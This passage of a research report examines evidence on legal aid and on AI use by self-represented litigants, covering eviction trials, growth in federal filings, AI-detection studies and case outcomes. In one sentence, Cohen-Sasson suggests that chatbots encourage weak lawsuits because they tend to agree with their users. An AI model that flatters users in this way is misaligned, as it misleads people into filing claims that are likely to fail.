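The Housing Court did much of the work that a tenant's lawyer would otherwise do. Before most hearings, the two sides had to meet a court employee called a Housing Specialist, who explained the law, looked into the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Nearly every case ended in an agreement, and the judge made only about one contested ruling for every four cases. Unemployment hearings were also easy for a layperson to get through because the judge asked many of the questions. Claimants without an offer of help won 72 percent of their cases, which left little room for improvement, although roughly 39 percent of them had found help elsewhere.

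An older pair of experiments fits this explanation. Stapleton and Teitelbaum, whose 1972 work Greiner and colleagues summarise, offered lawyers to young people in two juvenile courts. In one court, the share that judges found delinquent fell from 56 to 40 percent. In the other, the offer had no effect. The researchers attributed this to informal procedures that let the judge discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

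Greiner and colleagues also suggest that the Housing Court result arose because the legal aid lawyers there were too accommodating. Tenants offered a lawyer demanded a jury in 18 percent of cases in Housing Court and 81 percent in District Court. They filed 0.18 motions per case before judgment in Housing Court and 1.4 in District Court. The District Court lawyers may have won better terms by confronting landlords with a long and expensive fight. Such pressure, like the threat behind a nuisance suit, works for tenants with weak cases as well as strong ones. The fall in lost homes from 62 to 34 percent is therefore good evidence that lawyers help tenants, but weaker evidence that results became more accurate.

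The two legal aid offices also chose their clients differently. The District Court office wrote to tenants soon after landlords sued them, and took only cases in which it thought a lawyer would turn a loss into a win. The Housing Court office did not screen in this way, and it believes this is why its trial found no effect. Greiner and colleagues doubt this, because some of its cases must have been winnable and should have produced at least a small difference. But the trial could not have distinguished a small difference from chance, so it does not rule out the office's explanation. If a fifth of the Housing Court cases had been like those in the District Court, where the effect was 28 points, the overall effect would have been less than six points, well within the Housing Court trial's margin of error.

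Legal aid staff told Seron and colleagues that the Manhattan lawyers worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiated a realistic time to pay it, pursued the welfare office when it had paid too little or had paid the wrong landlord, and got rent reductions where a landlord had failed to make repairs on time. This work should have brought results closer to the law. Later evidence from the same city suggests that such help works on a larger scale too. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* used the gradual introduction of free lawyers for poor New York tenants to estimate their effect, with court data from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained a lawyer were less likely to lose the right to their home and faced smaller money judgments. The study covered an ordinary public programme instead of a small pilot with hand-picked judges, though it was not a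 randomized trial.

Sandefur (2015), in *Elements of Professional Expertise*, combined 17 studies that covered about 18,000 cases over four decades. The studies differed so much in design that she could estimate only broad ranges, and few can have been randomized. She still concludes that lawyers may have a very large effect on results. Part of the effect seems to come from handling procedure, since lawyers help more where the documents and steps are more complex. A lawyer's presence may also change how the court behaves. Sandefur told the University of Illinois news bureau that a lawyer's appearance in a type of case that usually has none "makes everyone stop and think that maybe this case is different", and the court may then actually apply the law.

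That effect would be hard to reproduce with a drafting tool. A well-organised answer might make a judge look more closely at a case while such answers are rare, but it won't make a case stand out once most tenants can produce one. Tailored cover letters lost their value to employers in much the same way.

### What classes and forms can do

Everyone in the two Massachusetts eviction trials received some self-help, so neither trial can show how much the classes and forms achieved. The District Court trial does show how much a lawyer added to them, which is the more useful comparison for judging AI.

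Almost all tenants in the District Court's comparison group had no legal help after the class, where they had learned how an eviction case works and staff had helped them with their first papers. The group demanded a jury in 74 percent of cases, nearly as often as the tenants offered a lawyer, and filed an average of 0.81 motions before judgment, far more than either group in the Housing Court. Although many contested their cases in these filings, they lost their homes almost twice as often as the tenants offered a lawyer. Much of the lawyers' contribution must have come after the opening papers, or from the landlord's knowledge that a lawyer would follow them up. Researchers who tracked tenants in one California court likewise found that help with drafting an answer had no measurable effect on how cases ended, though that help was not assigned at random.

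This counts against the idea that cheap drafting alone will even up evictions, because opening papers are the easiest thing for a chatbot to supply. But unlike a class, a chatbot remains available for the rest of the case. A tenant can ask it about the landlord's reply, a settlement offer or the next deadline, whereas the District Court's comparison group had nobody to ask.

Self-help may matter more for people who would otherwise default. In the Housing Court trial, tenants filed answers in more than 80 percent of the cases that reached court, and only one of 137 cases ended in a judgment because the tenant never appeared. In Los Angeles, about a third of eviction cases end in default. The class doesn't explain all of the difference, since people who call legal aid and keep an appointment are unlikely to ignore a lawsuit. Still, the Massachusetts figures show that nearly all laypeople who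 seek help early can take part in their cases without their own lawyer.

### How opponents and courts responded

None of the four trials measured what the other side spent, so they cannot settle whether help for one side sets off an arms race. Their court records do show how long cases took and how many motions people filed. In Manhattan, cases in the group offered lawyers lasted about 111 days, compared with 82 in the control group, without significantly more motions. Only 13 percent of cases in the offered group had motions after judgment, compared with 29 percent in the control group. Tenants file these motions to postpone an eviction, undo a harsh settlement or get back into an apartment, and each one reopens a finished case. Seron and colleagues suggest that lawyers prevented them by negotiating better settlements that people kept to. The page-count model leaves out the possibility that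 work done properly at the start avoids more work later.

In the Housing Court, landlords filed 0.58 motions per case against tenants with an offer of full help and 0.57 against the others. This is consistent with the prediction that a represented opponent fights back, because the tenants with full help filed hardly any more motions themselves, so their landlords had nothing extra to answer. In the District Court, tenants with an offer filed about 70 percent more motions before judgment than those without and kept their homes far more often. This also made more work for the court, as the contest model predicts when a weaker party gains strength. Ninety percent of the District Court landlords had lawyers, who would have charged for dealing with those motions.

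Before a hearing, the Harvard students in the unemployment trial usually wrote to the employer for the client's personnel file. Sometimes they had the client ask for it instead, because they worried that a letter from a legal aid office might remind the employer of the appeal and prompt it to bring a lawyer. Using a chatbot would not in itself alert the employer, but sending a long, formal demand written with one might.

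The longer cases in these trials affected people differently. A tenant who stays for another month gains time to find money or a new home, while the landlord may lose a month's rent. An unemployed person wrongly denied benefits gains nothing by waiting. In systems whose main virtue is speed, a legal tool that makes every case more thorough could therefore hurt the people it is meant to help.

### AI in legal aid offices

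A trial of AI help on the same pattern would offer a tool to a random half of a group of self-represented litigants and compare how the two halves' cases ended. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) instead surveyed 202 people who work in legal aid and gave 91 people paid AI tools for up to two months. The participants were professionals, and the study did not measure how their clients' cases ended.

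In March 2024, the legal news service Law360 reported the first results from a trial of GPT-4, the legal research assistant CoCounsel, and Gavel, which turns templates into fillable forms. Ninety percent of participants said they had become more productive, though only a quarter called the increase medium or high. Three-quarters planned to keep using AI. Participants managed the risk of errors by using the tools for safer tasks, such as summarising documents, translating, starting research and writing first drafts. One pro bono director used Gavel to convert a power of attorney into a form that volunteers could complete.

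Everyone in the pilot had AI, and a random subset also received examples from colleagues, office hours and personal assistance. In that group, 88 percent reported that AI had a positive effect on their work, compared with 62 percent of those who had only the tools. These figures are self-reported and concern models that companies have long since replaced, but the gap is large, and it appeared among professionals who already knew the law. A tenant using a chatbot alone would have none of this support. Women were a third as likely as men to be using AI at the start, but by the end their results were about the same as men's.

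Legal aid offices have since taken up AI quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites Illinois surveys in which 90 percent of legal aid professionals reported little or no use of AI in 2024 and 74 percent reported using it a year later. Chien and Kim expect larger gains from tools that legal aid lawyers design and oversee for the public to use directly. An office that uses AI to save each lawyer some time can take a few more clients, but it will still turn most people away.

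### How accurate AI is, and who catches the mistakes

Williams cites older research in which general chatbots gave wrong answers to between 58 and 82 percent of questions about court decisions. Commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent. Models have since improved substantially at legal research and reasoning, so these figures should not be applied to today's chatbots.

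Recent tests are much harder. The Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, consists of demanding tasks with many steps. Zhang and colleagues report that the best model fully passed about a quarter of them when the testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark in October 2026. They also cite tests of long legal reasoning and contract review that found substantial weaknesses. Their employer, micro1, produces those tests, but the Vals AI result does not depend on micro1.

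A model that scores one-quarter on long tasks may get a tenant's answer right more often than that, because a full pass requires meeting every requirement and a short answer has fewer of them. Suppose that a model meets each requirement 93 percent of the time, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. It would get everything right on 23 percent of tasks with 20 requirements, but on 70 percent of short answers with five. Eviction answers also draw on a fairly small set of recurring defences.

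In other ways, a law-firm test may overstate how well AI would help people without lawyers. The person who sets the task knows which documents matter and which law applies. A tenant may not mention that the heating failed all winter, because nobody has told them that it could reduce the rent they owe. A chatbot might ask about the heating, or write a fluent answer that leaves out the tenant's best defence. A benchmark that supplies all the relevant facts at the start does not test whether a chatbot would ask for missing ones, or whether a tenant follows correct advice, files the paper in the right court or pays the fee.

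Williams separates errors present in a document, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission. A careful reader can check a citation, but nothing in the document points to a missing defence, so finding one means redoing the legal work. Lawyers can do that if they take the time. Williams found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI legal writing.

That gap matters because the harm depends on how often users catch mistakes as well as how often the tool makes them. If a lawyer's tool makes a serious mistake in 30 percent of drafts and the lawyer catches nine out of ten, 3 percent of the filed papers are wrong. If a tenant's tool makes a serious mistake in only 10 percent of drafts but the tenant catches one in ten, 9 percent of the filed papers are wrong. Accuracy tests measure only the tool, so they are a poor guide to which person will file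 the sounder paper.

More relevant tests are possible. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes a paper by Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and others on why legal AI is so hard to assess. Good tests are expensive, much of the data is confidential, and the developers, firms and academics who could run them have different incentives. Guha and his co-authors would spend limited funds on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are especially likely to rely on consumer chatbots. Testing answers to eviction or debt questions would also be sensible, because a housing or consumer lawyer could draw up a checklist of what a sound answer must contain.

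### Which parts of a lawyer's help AI could supply

AI is best suited to helping people respond to a lawsuit at all. A general chatbot can explain a summons, work out a deadline from the papers and draft an answer from a tenant's account. The Housing Court trial suggests that laypeople who get this kind of help early seldom default, and the contest model suggests that the first filing does the most good. But a chatbot cannot help someone who has not asked. To reach such people, the District Court's legal aid office wrote to tenants soon after their landlords sued, and a court or charity could direct people to an AI tool in the same way.

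Much of what the Manhattan lawyers did also looks feasible for AI. Checking a landlord's figures against rent receipts is arithmetic, and a chatbot can explain rules on repairs or emergency grants. Its usefulness depends on whether it prompts the tenant for the right documents and has accurate information about local rules. The lawyers also had to get a welfare office to correct its mistakes, which can take weeks of calls and letters. A chatbot can write the letters, but the tenant has to keep pressing the office.

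Some procedural steps help anyone who takes them. In Massachusetts at the time of the trials, a tenant who requested the landlord's evidence within a week of the complaint automatically postponed the trial by two weeks. The class taught people to do this with a form, and AI could spread such knowledge to every tenant in a state. A tenant with a real defence could use the two weeks to prepare it, but even a tenant without one would get to stay in the home longer, perhaps at the landlord's expense. If everyone used the step, courts might well change the rule.

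How much AI could help with negotiation is harder to judge. Most Housing Court cases ended in an agreement, and the lawyer for the day typically spent 10 to 25 minutes with a tenant in the hallway before a mediation session of similar length. In that time, a tenant could photograph a proposed settlement and ask a chatbot what it means. This might have warned the widower who signed away $23,000 from the future sale of his house. But it would not replace having someone at the table who knows what the judge usually does and can refuse on the tenant's behalf.

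A chatbot cannot appear in court or credibly threaten to try a case. In the District Court trial, tenants in the comparison group had completed forms and often demanded a jury, but 62 percent still lost their homes. Tenants with a good chatbot would probably do better than that and worse than tenants with a lawyer, but the trials don't show where in that range they would land. A new trial would need about 760 tenants, roughly six times as many as the District Court trial, to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 62 to 52 percent in the share who lose their homes.

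## Court records on how many more people file and whether AI is the cause

The trials described above tested lawyers, classes and forms. Evidence on how self-represented litigants use AI comes mostly from court records, the most complete of which are federal. The federal records show that many more people have sued without a lawyer since ChatGPT appeared. It is harder to establish that AI caused the increase, because almost everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, leaving researchers without an obvious comparison group.

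### The growth in federal filings

Shah and Levy counted self-represented filings among more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since fiscal 2005. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, which can dominate the totals. In fiscal 2020, for example, suits over 3M earplugs in one Florida district made up 90 percent of all self-represented filings by people outside prison, according to Zhang and colleagues. Federal fiscal years end on 30 September, so fiscal 2023 was the first in which people could use ChatGPT.

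| Fiscal year | Self-represented filings | Share of all filings |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The number of federal civil cases filed by people without lawyers rose in fiscal 2023, but their share of filings did not, because lawyers also filed more cases that year. After that, the share rose too. By fiscal 2025, people without lawyers accounted for 59 percent of the growth in federal civil filings since the earlier period, although they filed only about a sixth of the cases.

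Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in fiscal 2015–2022 to 39,167 in fiscal 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. This fits the filing model, in which easier drafting leads people to sue who otherwise would not have.

Lawyers have not lost much federal work overall, though the size and direction of the change depend on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues find that represented filings in fiscal 2025 were 21 percent higher than in fiscal 2022, which was a low year, but 3 percent lower than in fiscal 2019. Cohen-Sasson compares quarterly averages before and after ChatGPT's release and also finds a 3 percent fall. Self-represented filings rose by more than half in all three comparisons. Some people may still have dropped their lawyers, since new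 clients could have offset the loss.

The growth is also widespread. In all but six states, self-represented litigants filed more cases in fiscal 2025 than in the busiest year before ChatGPT. The growth does not seem to come from a few people who sue constantly. Shah and Levy matched plaintiffs by surname and found only a small increase in repeat filing compared with the increase in new filers, though surnames are a crude way to identify people.

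### Which kinds of case grew

Shah and Levy divided 86 case types into two groups by how common self-representation was before ChatGPT. In the group where it was already common, which includes civil rights and foreclosure, the self-represented share rose sharply. It barely moved in the other group, which includes patents, insurance and product liability. Federal courts publish fill-in complaint templates for case types that make up 63 percent of the first group's cases, but for none of the types in the second group.

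Zhang and colleagues give the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer for broader families of cases. Multiplying each share by the number of cases gives a rough count of the people involved:

| Type of case | Share without a lawyer, 2010–2022 | Share, 2025 | Approximate number a year, 2010–2022 | Approximate number, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | 10,100 | 20,200 |
| Other statutes, including consumer credit | 11.2% | 21.5% | 2,700 | 5,900 |
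| Immigration | 27.5% | 24.7% | 900 | 3,100 |
| Torts (injury and similar claims) | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2,300 | 3,300 |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Labour | 2.9% | 4.4% | 500 | 600 |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | 400 | 600 |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% | 1,100 | 600 |

Civil rights suits, which include claims of discrimination at work and in housing, account for about 60 percent of the growth in the number of people suing alone. The self-represented share of real property cases rose even though slightly fewer people sued alone, because lawyers filed far fewer cases. In immigration, the self-represented share fell while the number more than tripled. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the recent immigration activity to detained immigrants challenging their detention during the government's enforcement surge, so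 some of the federal growth has an obvious cause other than AI.

The contrast between simple and complex cases is also weaker when growth is measured proportionally. A rise from 4.2 to 6.7 percent is smaller in percentage points than one from 26 to 38 percent, but it is the larger proportional increase. By that measure, self-representation grew about as fast in contract and labour cases as in civil rights. Intellectual property and social security are still exceptions. Patent and copyright suits need specialist knowledge as well as drafting, and most people who appeal a social security decision can already get a representative whose fee the law caps.

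### Signs of AI in the complaints

These counts don't show who used AI, so researchers have also examined the wording of complaints. Shah and Levy took 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector that flags text whose wording suggests AI helped to draft it. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be from 13 to 24 percent.

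Shah and Levy drew the 1,600 documents from all complaints, including those written by lawyers. Jason Tashea, who wrote Georgetown Law's response to the study, mistakenly describes the sample as complaints by self-represented litigants. The documents came from a public archive that relies on uploads by its users, many of them lawyers and journalists, and Shah and Levy believe it has too few complaints by people without lawyers. The 18 percent is therefore an estimate for complaints in general, and the figure for self-represented litigants alone is probably higher.

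Tashea also doubts the detectors. He cites Stanford research in which they disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and a test in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that it seldom raises false alarms on federal complaints as a whole. This is weaker evidence about complaints that immigrants write themselves, because few of the 800 are likely to be theirs.

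Missed AI text is probably the bigger problem, and it would make the true share higher than measured. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), a recent version of Pangram caught only 32 percent of mathematical proofs written by AI. Stanford HAI explains that legal writing poses a similar difficulty because its narrow vocabulary and frequent standard wording give a detector fewer clues.

Cohen-Sasson built a measure of AI prose that anyone can inspect. He ranked 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases, filed between fiscal 2018 and 2025, on three features. AI tends to write sentences of more even length, favour certain words, and repeat itself less within a short passage. He flagged a complaint if its three ranks averaged above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of older complaints that also passed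 the threshold. This left an increase of 13.9 percentage points among complaints written freely and 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

The flagged share rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weak evidence because almost anything else that grew over those three years would have done the same. As a stronger check, he tested whether the three features appear together, as they should if they have a common source. The share of freely written complaints with all three rose from 2.1 percent before ChatGPT to 8.3 percent afterwards. The later figure was 2.6 times what chance alone would produce, up from 1.3 times before. Of the AI-flagged complaints, 79 percent came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70 percent of the unflagged ones, so AI drafting is not mainly a habit of experienced litigants.

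The Stanford study of state courts started with filings that almost certainly involved AI, taken from the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges accused someone of using fictitious citations. The team used these filings and a set of comparison documents to calibrate existing AI detectors, which otherwise failed or needed extensive tuning. They then estimated how many complaints in four state courts were more like the filings with fake citations than like filings written before ChatGPT.

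On this measure, more than a third of the 2026 complaints in both Santa Clara and San Francisco counties showed signs of AI, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The figure excludes the debt suits that companies file in bulk, so the share across all civil complaints could be quite different. The study also covers only complaints, so it does not show how many tenants or debtors used AI to answer one.

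Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara, the share of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints with signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. Among complaints filed by lawyers, the share was about a third. If the overall share is not much above a third, lawyers must have filed most of the AI-flagged complaints, because they file most of the cases. AI is therefore making drafting easier for plaintiffs with and without lawyers, and presumably for the lawyers who oppose them too.

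The Stanford team calls its estimates conservative because people who let a fake citation through are likely to be careless users, and a thoroughly edited complaint may no longer resemble those users' complaints. The estimate for Santa Clara was close to zero in 2022, when people without lawyers were already writing their own complaints, so the method is not simply flagging their usual style as AI. However, the result depends heavily on the detector's settings.

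### From using AI to filing because of it

Someone who drafts a complaint with AI might have sued without it. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the state court study, told Focal News that many self-represented litigants use AI in place of internet searches or library visits.

A rough calculation from Cohen-Sasson's figures suggests that visible AI drafting could explain less than a third of the federal growth, even if everyone who used it would otherwise have stayed out of court. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35 percent of the later filings are additional. In the two categories that grew most, the share of complaints that appear AI-drafted by his style measure rose by a net 9.8 percentage points, including complaints on court forms. The rest of the growth could come from AI help that leaves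 no trace in the text, such as a chatbot telling someone that they have a claim, or from something else.

The connection is easiest to see in Vermont, where self-represented filings rose from 51 in fiscal 2022 to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the new cases asked the federal court to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application. Shah and Levy traced them to online groups that shared instructions for using AI to write the papers and for filing them in Vermont, where the court is small and moves quickly. One person who wrote a guide drafted a petition with Microsoft Copilot, then paid a lawyer on the freelancing site Fiverr $150 to review it. These applicants had specific complaints about real delays. AI was only part of the method, though, and many of them might have filed using a shared template without AI. Vermont also adds less than half a percentage point to the national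 share.

Cohen-Sasson analyzed national data with an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the years before an event, extends it forward, and tests whether later figures jump away from it or follow a different slope. Before ChatGPT's release, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterward it rose by about three points a year, and by the end of fiscal 2025 it was roughly eight points above the old trend. There was no statistically significant jump at the release. A gradual rise would be expected if people slowly took up a new tool, but any other influence that grew over the same period would produce the same result.

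### The comparison with prisoners

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove some of those other influences by comparing cases filed outside prison with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. If a district changed its fees or how its clerks record lawyers, the change should affect both groups and cancel out in the comparison. Most prisoners cannot freely use a chatbot, so a change caused by AI should appear mainly outside prison. The court data are public and do not come from the researchers' employer, micro1.

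Relative to prisoners' petitions, the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases rose by 0.3 percentage points in fiscal 2023, 1.5 in fiscal 2024 and 6.6 in fiscal 2025. The gap between the groups was already changing before ChatGPT, and adjusting for that trend lowers the 2025 figure to 5.7. Zhang and colleagues also tested imaginary turning points between 2008 and 2020. The largest apparent increase over three years was 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the three years after ChatGPT.

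The comparison assumes that without AI the gap would have stayed on its earlier path. Prisoners are a poor match in one respect, since about 90 percent of them already had no lawyer. Anything that made people everywhere more willing to sue alone could raise the share outside prison a great deal and the prisoners' share hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues also compared odds, which allows for this. The odds that a case outside prison involved a self-represented party rose by about 70 percent relative to prisoners' cases, or about 50 percent after the adjustment for trend. But nearly all of that rise came in fiscal 2025, with almost none the year before.

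Part of the 6.6 points also comes from prisoners. The share outside prison rose by only 5.2 points between fiscal 2022 and 2025, so most of the rest probably reflects a fall in the prisoners' share, to 89.5 percent. But a second federal database, which records plaintiffs separately, puts the prisoners' share 1.7 points above its earlier average. Using that database would probably make the estimated effect smaller, but the rise outside prison would still be substantial.

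A more basic limit is that prisoners are cut off from chatbots but also less exposed to landlords, credit card companies and layoffs. The comparison can therefore help rule out changes inside the courts, but it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the lives of people outside prison, where Tashea looks for other explanations.

### Debt, enforcement and recessions

Tashea's first alternative explanation is household debt. People in financial trouble are more likely to end up in court and less able to pay a lawyer. If debt were the main cause, we would expect more defendants without lawyers and more plaintiffs too poor to pay the filing fee. But federal courts had fewer defendants without lawyers, and Cohen-Sasson finds that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Applied to his quarterly averages, those percentages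 mean that people who paid the fee account for about three-quarters of the growth.

Debt could still explain part of the rise in consumer credit cases, where people sue lenders, collectors and credit bureaus. Someone with serious debts may still be able to pay the $405 filing fee. But debt is a much less plausible explanation for the doubling of civil rights suits.

Zhang and colleagues find no rise in California small claims cases through June 2025. If people had simply become poorer or more inclined to sue, those cases should have increased too. Lawyers generally cannot appear in small claims court, and a plaintiff starts a case with a one-page form. The lack of a rise is therefore what one would expect if the difficulty of writing a complaint had previously held back the new federal plaintiffs.

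The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause. When agencies stop pursuing discrimination or abusive lending, people may have to sue for themselves, and the largest growth was in civil rights and consumer cases. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 percent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. But filings then rose by about 10,000 in a single year, more than the whole increase over the old average up to that point. Chatbot use also grew fastest in that year, so annual counts cannot separate the effects of chatbots and reduced enforcement.

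If weaker enforcement were the main reason, lawyers should also have brought many more civil rights cases. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that cases brought by plaintiffs with lawyers rose by about 13 percent over their earlier average, while cases brought by plaintiffs without lawyers doubled. This favours AI as the explanation, although lawyers turn down many claims that are too small or uncertain to pay for their time, and the people with those claims would have had to sue alone anyway.

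Tashea also points to earlier recessions, but accounts of the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 conflict. Shah and Levy cite research that found it had no visible effect on the rate of self-representation in federal courts. The yearly figures support this finding. The rate stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022, so any effect of that recession was at most half the size of the recent rise. Claims of a surge could still be true of state courts, which handle most foreclosures and debt suits, or of the number of self-represented cases, which can grow while the rate stays level. Either way, the United States was not in a recession in fiscal 2024 or 2025.

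AI is the most likely main cause of the federal growth, because none of the alternatives explains why the growth began before the change in enforcement, reached nearly every state, and came from plaintiffs who mostly could pay the filing fee, while small claims stayed flat. The records don't show whether AI accounts for half of the growth or nearly all of it. The annual counts end in September 2025, and both chatbots and their use in complaints have advanced a good deal since.

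### Whether state courts have seen the same growth

New civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract disputes drove the increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is responsible. AI probably explains little of a rise that early, since the self-represented share in federal courts had not changed by September 2023, and only about 1 percent of the federal complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from that year showed signs of AI. Contract cases also include debt collection, so household debt is a stronger explanation in state courts than in federal courts.

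Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts, where suing is usually cheaper and simpler. That may be right for suits that need a written account of what happened, and the Santa Clara figures suggest that most self-represented plaintiffs in such cases now use AI. But easier drafting should bring in few new plaintiffs where a short form is enough. A larger change in those courts would be more defendants filing an answer, which would not increase the number of cases.

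## Court records on outcomes and on the work each case makes

The growth in self-represented lawsuits shows that more people reach federal court, but not whether they get anything there or how much work their cases make for opponents and judges. Federal records list every filing and order in a case and how it ended, but not who deserved to win. Records of recent cases can also be misleading because many of those cases are still open.

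### Why recent cases can look worse than they are

Researchers can record an outcome only after a case ends, and the recent cases that have already ended are the quick ones. Shah and Levy illustrate this with two equally common, hypothetical kinds of case, one lasting 6 months and the other 18, so the true average is 12 months. Among cases filed 9 months before the data end, only the 6-month ones have closed, so the average seems to have halved.

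The same bias affects outcomes. Suppose judges dismiss all the six-month cases, while all the 18-month cases settle. The true dismissal rate is 50 percent, but among the recent cases that have closed it is 100 percent. Anyone who compared those cases with older ones might conclude that AI had hurt people's chances.

Shah and Levy avoid this by counting only what happened in each case's first 180 days. Their data run to 31 December 2025, so they keep only cases filed at least 180 days before then. They treat a 2016 case that settled after a year as still open, like a 2025 case that may settle later. A longer window would capture the outcomes of more slow cases but exclude more of the recent filings, from the period when AI use was highest.

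The method therefore describes only cases that end quickly. Shah and Levy appear to classify outcomes for about a third of self-represented cases, based on the number of filings. Few lawsuits reach trial within six months, so the window includes a much larger share of dismissals than of wins.

### How self-represented cases end

| Outcome within 180 days | Before AI | Since late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
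| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that outcomes have barely changed. Jason Tashea, in Georgetown Law's response, thinks they give too little attention to the fall in losses and the rise in settlements. He does not attribute either change to AI, but he argues that if people without lawyers are doing better, it is harder to call their cases a burden.

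Much of the fall in losses probably comes from a change in who the self-represented litigants are. The table appears to combine plaintiffs and defendants, and cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 19 percent of self-represented cases in fiscal 2015–2022 to about 9 percent in fiscal 2025. When a plaintiff's case fails early, courts usually record a dismissal, but when a defendant fails, they enter a judgment against the defendant. With fewer defendants, recorded losses would fall and dismissals would rise even if nobody's chances had changed. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79 to 76 percent, a small improvement at most.

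The three-point rise in settlements is also hard to interpret because the records do not give the amounts, and some settlements may be small payments to end nuisance suits.

### Complaints that look AI-drafted

The overall figures could obscure a difference between people who used AI and people who did not. To check, Cohen-Sasson compared self-represented complaints that his style measure flagged as probably AI-drafted with those it did not flag. All the complaints were filed in civil rights or other statutory cases after ChatGPT's release, and none was written on a court form.

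| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The dismissal figures exclude settlements and cases that plaintiffs withdrew. They come from 406 AI-flagged cases and 1,911 others, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percentage points, allowing for chance alone.

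The win rates are based on far fewer cases. Only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won three of them. One more win would have erased the difference. These rates are higher than the "under 1 percent" in Shah and Levy's table because they leave out cases dismissed or settled without a judgment for either side. Long before chatbots, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a 2018 study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

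Cohen-Sasson calls the pattern a paradox because the complaints that look more professional do worse. But his comparison does not follow every case for the same length of time, and about a quarter of the cases filed after ChatGPT's release were still open. AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so on average they are newer and have had less time to finish. Those that have closed will therefore include too many quick dismissals, as in the example of the 6-month and 18-month cases. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that open cases may distort his results. Repeating the comparison with the same follow-up time for every case would show how much of the gap remains.

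### Why AI-flagged complaints might do worse

If some of the gap is real, it may be because AI makes a complaint read better without strengthening the claim. A federal complaint needs facts that make the claim plausible, and citations cannot supply them. This would explain why AI drafting fails to help, but not why AI-flagged complaints do worse. That would also require the legal prose to take the place of facts, or the citations to be wrong.

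Another possibility is that easier drafting has led people to file weaker claims. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Cohen-Sasson adds that a lawyer might have warned these people that their case was weak. A chatbot may encourage them instead, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

The new cases do not seem much weaker than the old ones, judging by the overall counts. By the second quarter of 2025, about 2,000 more self-represented cases were ending within 180 days each quarter than before AI. Roughly 1,300 of the additional endings, or 65 percent, were dismissals, compared with 60 percent of endings earlier. About 500, or 25 percent, were settlements, compared with 20 percent earlier. If AI had mainly brought in hopeless claims, dismissals should make up much more of the increase and settlements much less. The comparison is rough,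 because a settlement does not prove that a claim was sound.

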